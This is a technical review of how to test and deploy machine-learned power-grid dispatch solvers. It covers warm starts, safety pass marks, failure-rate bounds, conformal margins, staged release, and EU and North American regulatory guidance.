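Starting the solver from a learned prediction that included the prices cut the iterations by 76%, but starting from even a perfect dispatch without the prices didn't help. Earlier studies reported savings of 30–46% from predictions without prices. According to Suri and colleagues, those studies measured the savings against a start with every voltage at 1 and every angle at 0, which is worse than the solver's default.

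They also found that one widely used program silently replaced the user's starting point with its own. After they first tried to work around this, two different models gave identical iteration counts in every case, because a preliminary power flow calculation had turned both predictions into the same starting point. A tester can detect such a fault by supplying two very different starting points and checking that the iteration counts differ.

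Taheri and Molzahn, in *Not All Warm Starts Help*, tested exact solutions as starting points on 18 grids with up to 30,000 buses. A complete starting point typically cut solving time by 48% with prices and by 14% without them. But 12 of the 14 combinations that supplied prices and only some of the voltages, angles and generator outputs typically slowed the solver down. Starting from a DC solution was slower than the ordinary start on 12 of the 18 grids, counting the time for the DC solve. A learned model that makes errors would probably save less time than the exact solutions did.

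For convex problems such as DC-OPF, the benefit of warm starts depends on the algorithm. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026), they made the SCS solver 1.64 times faster but didn't help Gurobi, a commercial solver.

The best evidence for the reply comes from large AC grids. Bhan and colleagues used 100 solved cases to adapt GridSFM to each of four grids, then used its predictions both as starting points for a full optimisation and for AC projection. The iteration columns show how many iterations the conventional solver needed to finish 90 of 100 test cases.

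| Grid | Flat start | DC start | GridSFM start | Projection | Projection's cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 buses | 101 | 87 | 68 | 35 | 0.55% |
| 2,000 buses | 422 | 157 | 103 | 46 | 0.67% |
| 6,470 buses | 233 | Not reached | 340 | 74 | 2.04% |
| 10,000 buses | 295 | 282 | 87 | 45 | 0.57% |

On the 2,000-bus grid, a simple DC start achieved most of GridSFM's gain over the flat start. On the 10,000-bus grid, GridSFM did much better than both. Each iteration took about half a second, so the flat start took about 148 seconds, the GridSFM start 44 seconds and projection 23 seconds. On a grid like this, a prediction that always needs repair can still save a lot of time, especially if the operator accepts a slightly more expensive dispatch. On the 6,470-bus grid, the GridSFM start took longer than the flat start, but projection was still faster.

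The test cases varied loads, prices, limits and generator outages in the same ways as the 100 training cases, so they don't show how much time a warm start saves under an unfamiliar shift or after a line outage. A poor prediction can also prevent the conventional solver from converging. Before GridSFM was adapted to the 10,000-bus grid, the solver failed in all 100 cases when started from the model's predictions, but succeeded in all 100 from the flat start. If a prediction fails the safety check, the fallback should therefore use the reference solver's ordinary starting point, unless tests under stressed conditions show that a warm start is reliable.

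## Deciding whether to deploy

An operator that deploys a learned solver also deploys the detector, the power flow check, the correction step and the fallback, so the decision depends on how well they work together. One sensible sequence is:

1. Set pass marks for each group of operating conditions before testing begins.
2. Test the whole chain, from the incoming data to the orders that reach the generators.
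3. Run the chain beside the existing solver without acting on its answers.
4. Release it in stages.
5. Repeat the tests when the grid, its limits or its prices change.

### Pass marks

Anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the solver meets. In the Delft study, the same surrogate ranked last at one threshold and first at another.

The most important pass mark is the number of unsafe dispatches the operator will accept each year. Random tests cannot show that there will be none, however many are run. The existing solver's record is a more realistic standard than zero, since its dispatches may also break AC limits. The operator can run a power flow calculation on a year of past dispatches, count the violations, and require the new chain to do no worse on the same cases.

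Other thresholds should cover the largest violation, the share of answers that arrive before the deadline, and the cost gap. The chain should raise an alarm every time no feasible dispatch exists.

A pass mark for safety is useless if doing nothing would meet it. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on power systems, compares five approaches to voltage control, including voltage droop (a fixed rule) and no control. Under ordinary conditions, all five had zero or almost zero voltage violations, so the test couldn't show that any of them made the grid safer. A similar baseline for dispatch is to repeat the previous dispatch and let the slack generator cover the change in load, and if this baseline passes, the test cases are too easy.

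### How many tests are enough

Suppose a chain releases an unsafe dispatch with probability *p*, and *n* independent tests show no failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the solver's failure rate could still be 0.3%. An operator that dispatches every five minutes makes 105,120 dispatches a year, so that rate would mean about 315 failures a year. To show that the solver fails at most about once a year, the tester needs about 315,000 tests without a failure, or three years of live operation without one.

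Testing this many cases is practical in simulation. At 0.84 seconds per case, 315,000 cases on the 118-bus grid take about three days on one processor core. The same number of cases on a 10,000-bus grid, at one minute each, would take about 219 days on one core, or just over two days on 100 cores.

If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing at most one unsafe dispatch a year would take about 500,000 tests. Repairing the solver and rerunning the same cases doesn't restore the original bound, because the developers have seen those cases. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even if each solver is tested on new cases. A solver with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so if a vendor submits 20 such solvers, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

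A bound on the overall failure rate can hide a dangerous condition that occurs rarely. Suppose the load on the three-bus grid exceeds 150 MW for 20 hours a year and line 1-2 is out for three days. The next table shows how many clean tests would limit each group to one unsafe dispatch a year, and how many cases from each group a random sample of 1,000 would contain:

| Condition | Dispatches a year | Clean tests needed | Expected cases in a random 1,000 |
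|---|---|---|---|
| Intact grid, load up to 150 MW | 104,016 | 312,048 | 990 |
| Intact grid, load above 150 MW | 240 | 720 | 2 |
| Line 1-2 out | 864 | 2,592 | 8 |

The rare conditions need few tests, but the tester has to create those cases deliberately. The allowances in this table add up to three unsafe dispatches a year. An operator may want a stricter threshold for heavy load, when other lines have less spare capacity to carry the flow from a line that trips.

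These bounds apply only to conditions drawn the same way as the test cases. If the 315,000 cases include no outage of line 1-2, they provide no bound for days when that line is out. Worst-case certificates don't depend on sampling, but they cover only the grid model and input range used in the proof.

### Testing the whole chain

Multiplying the failure rates of separate components can give a badly wrong result when their failures share a cause. Suppose the learned solver is unsafe in 1% of cases and, in a separate test, the power flow check misses 1% of unsafe dispatches. If these failures were independent, one dispatch in 10,000 would be unsafe and still pass the check, or about 11 a year with a dispatch every five minutes. But suppose a tenth of the solver's failures occur because the network data are out of date. The check uses the same data and could miss all of them, letting through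 about 105 unsafe dispatches a year.

The previous section's tests with late or faulty network data therefore have to run on the whole chain and include the deadline. If the fallback produces a safe dispatch only after the operator has had to send orders, that case counts as a failure.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a safety margin. Suppose a power flow surrogate checks the flow on a line. The tester collects *n* cases that played no part in training and calculates the true flow minus the predicted flow in each. After sorting these errors from lowest to highest, the tester takes the one at position

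$$
k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil
$$

as the margin, where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to fall at any position among the *n* + 1. The true flow therefore exceeds the prediction plus the margin with probability at most α.

With 999 cases and a miss rate of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If this is 4 MW, the program accepts a dispatch only when the predicted flow on line 1-3 is at most 96 MW, which is 4 MW below the 100 MW limit.

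The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how good the surrogate is, but a 1% miss rate could still allow about 1,050 unsafe dispatches a year. To reduce that to about one a year, a miss rate of one in 105,120, the tester needs at least 105,119 cases. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them.

The guarantee also fails under a hidden change. In the earlier example with line 1-2 out, the surrogate predicts 93 MW and the margin raises this to 97 MW, so the program accepts a dispatch that actually puts 140 MW on line 1-3.

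Researchers have developed several ways to deal with shift:

- **Weighting.** If outages are more common in operation than in the collected cases, the tester can give the outage cases more weight. This can't help if there are none.
- **Separate margins.** The tester can calculate one margin for the intact grid and another for each outage. Each group then needs enough cases of its own.
- **Adaptive margins.** The program widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slowly after correct answers. In live dispatch, it would have to learn from overloads that had already happened.
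- **Distributionally robust margins.** The tester chooses a margin that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the collected data.

For the robust version, let ε be the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. A margin with a miss rate of α on the old distribution has a miss rate of at most α + ε on the new one. If an outage that is absent from the data lasts for 0.5% of the year, an annual miss rate of 1% can rise to at most 1.5%, but every dispatch accepted during the outage could be unsafe.

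Choosing ε is difficult because operating records contain few outages, and a simulator, which can produce any outage, has errors. The tester can compare the simulator with the records under conditions that both cover and use the difference to widen the margin. This assumes that the simulator is about as accurate for the missing outages as for the recorded conditions.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) concerns a related task, finding the outages that would overload a line. Conformal methods suit this screening because there can be too many cases to run a full power flow calculation on each. An operator checking a single dispatch can run the full calculation instead.

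Results for learned voltage control also may not carry over to dispatch. Voltage control mainly adjusts reactive power to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses, and an operator who rejects a learned controller's answer can use droop control or make no adjustment. In *PowerZooJax*, making no adjustment averaged 0.93 time steps with violations per episode under heavy load, compared with 0.33 for droop control and 0.23 for the best learned methods. Dispatch has no equivalent of making no adjustment, because generation has to follow demand.

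### Running beside the existing solver

In a parallel run, the learned chain receives live data and produces a dispatch by the deadline, but the generators follow the existing solver. The operator records both dispatches and checks them against the same network. This can reveal problems that a simulation misses, such as late measurements, mismatched equipment names or a server that slows down when other programs are busy.

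Five-minute dispatch produces 8,640 cases in 30 days. If they were independent and all safe, the failure rate would be below 0.035% with 95% confidence, or about 36 unsafe dispatches a year. But conditions change slowly. If each hour provides only one independent case, the month provides 720, and the bound rises to about 438 unsafe dispatches a year. A month in spring also doesn't show how the solver handles a winter peak. Ideally, the run should last a year, with simulated cases for outages that don't happen during that time.

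The existing solver's decisions can also make the learned solver look better than it is. Suppose load rises towards 165 MW and the existing solver has already raised generator 2 to 20 MW. If the learned solver then orders 30 MW, the generator needs to add only 10 MW. If the learned solver had been in control and had left generator 2 at zero, the generator would have to add all 30 MW in five minutes, which might be too fast. The tester can find such cases by running a simulation in which each learned dispatch becomes the starting point for the next.

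### Releasing it in stages

Scenario studies are a natural first use because errors matter less there. Next, the solver can advise control-room staff, who decide whether to use its dispatch. ERCOT similarly describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. Staff may start approving recommendations out of habit, so the power flow check is still necessary.

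The operator can limit the first live stage to the intact grid at ordinary loads and use the existing solver for everything else. It can add heavier loads and planned outages once the chain has met the pass marks for those groups. Limiting how far each generator's output may differ from the existing solver's dispatch would reduce the effect of errors, but would require a full conventional solve every time.

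A limited release makes failures less frequent, but one failure can still be severe. In the European disturbance of January 2021, the grid split 42 seconds after a coupler disconnected. Correcting a bad dispatch at the next five-minute run may be too late, so the safety check has to finish before the orders go out.

The operator also needs a rule for going back to the previous stage. If the true rate is one unsafe dispatch a year, as claimed, the chance of at least one in the first month is 8%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.3%. The operator should therefore investigate a single failure in that month, which doesn't by itself disprove the claimed rate, and treat two as strong evidence against it. A severe overload should end the stage even if it is the only failure.

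### When to repeat the tests

Every pass mark, margin and sample-size bound applies only to the version of the solver, data systems and grid that was tested. A new generator changes the solver's list of outputs, so most solvers will need retraining before they can dispatch it. The operator should also repeat the tests when prices leave the operating range, and after retraining the solver or updating the software that supplies its data.

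A new line can cause an overload even though it adds capacity. Suppose the three-bus grid starts without line 1-2, the load is 165 MW, and generator 1 costs $50. The cheapest dispatch is 85 MW from generator 1 and 80 MW from generator 2, which puts line 2-3 at its limit. When line 1-2 enters service, the same dispatch puts 81.7 MW on line 2-3, 2% above the limit, so a solver that was correct before the upgrade becomes unsafe if it doesn't adapt.

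If the limit on line 1-3 falls from 100 to 90 MW, the previously safe dispatch that assigns a 140 MW load to generator 1 overloads the line by 4%. If the limit rises to 110 MW, every dispatch that was feasible remains feasible, but may cost more than necessary. At a load of 165 MW, the old optimum costs $3,900 an hour, while generator 1 could now serve the whole load for $3,300.

*PowerZooJax* shows why a change in limits needs its own test. The methods looked about equally safe in its ordinary test, which allows voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit, but differed in a separate test that narrowed the range to between 0.96 and 1.04. Doubling solar capacity was a weak test of the upper limit because no voltage rose above 1.00.

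Repeating every test for each small change may be impractical. After a planned outage that earlier tests covered, the operator can rerun a few hundred cases to confirm that the data are correct. A change that creates conditions outside those tests requires new cases and a return to parallel running for those conditions.

### European rules

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies which systems count as safety components. A system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, with no safety-related role, does not count. But a system does count if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

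A bad dispatch from a learned solver can overload a line and contribute to a blackout if the separate power flow check fails. A vendor could still argue for exemption on the grounds that the solver only reduces costs and the check protects the grid. That argument is weaker if the solver's answers go directly to generators, or if the check depends on another learned model.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk class, but none is a learned dispatch solver. Demand forecasting is outside the class because other systems handle the core safety functions. Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision is also outside it, even though, according to the page, an error could cause poor dispatch and affect stability. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, including load distribution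 and grid stability, is high-risk. A detector attached to a learned solver could therefore be high-risk even if the solver isn't. But the page places similar anomaly detection outside the class when a human checks the results, so the boundary is hard to apply.

These examples come from draft guidelines. The Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) notes in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that they are not exhaustive and may change. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the amendment was signed. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds another condition from the draft: the organisation using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

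The duties for this high-risk class apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The original date was 2 August 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that retrains its solver daily should get legal advice on whether the exemption would last.

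For high-risk systems, the Act sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data and requires technical documentation. Providers may test these systems in real conditions before putting them into service if they follow a testing plan, which could matter for an early stage of live use. The Act does not set a required feasibility rate for dispatch solvers. Technical standards were meant to explain how to comply, but they were delayed, which the amendment lists as one reason for postponing the duties.

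### Guidance from grid and security bodies

In May 2026, the North American reliability body NERC published a guideline in response to the growth of AI data centres. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes it as voluntary guidance on managing these centres and other large electricity users. NERC's guideline doesn't concern machine learning in dispatch, but it gives testers useful load conditions to include, since such sites can change demand rapidly, disconnect suddenly or oscillate.

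Other grid bodies have published more on machine learning itself. Texas RE, the regional reliability organisation, gave a talk in March on AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks (Texas RE, 2026). PJM (2024) listed five core needs for deploying AI and sustaining it long term, and four lessons from its own experiments. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, finished a technical brochure in mid-2024 on the growing use of machine learning in network operation and control.

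The closest official guidance on continued testing comes from security agencies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment and warns about models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* summarises the principles, which include continuous testing, human and technical oversight, and covering AI in incident response plans. The US National Security Agency joined in releasing the guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

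As of October 2026, no regulator or grid reliability body appears to have published a standard test for learned dispatch solvers. There also seems to be no agreed pass mark, required number of cases or common set of outages. An operator buying such a solver therefore has to write these requirements into the contract, along with who pays for new tests when the grid changes.
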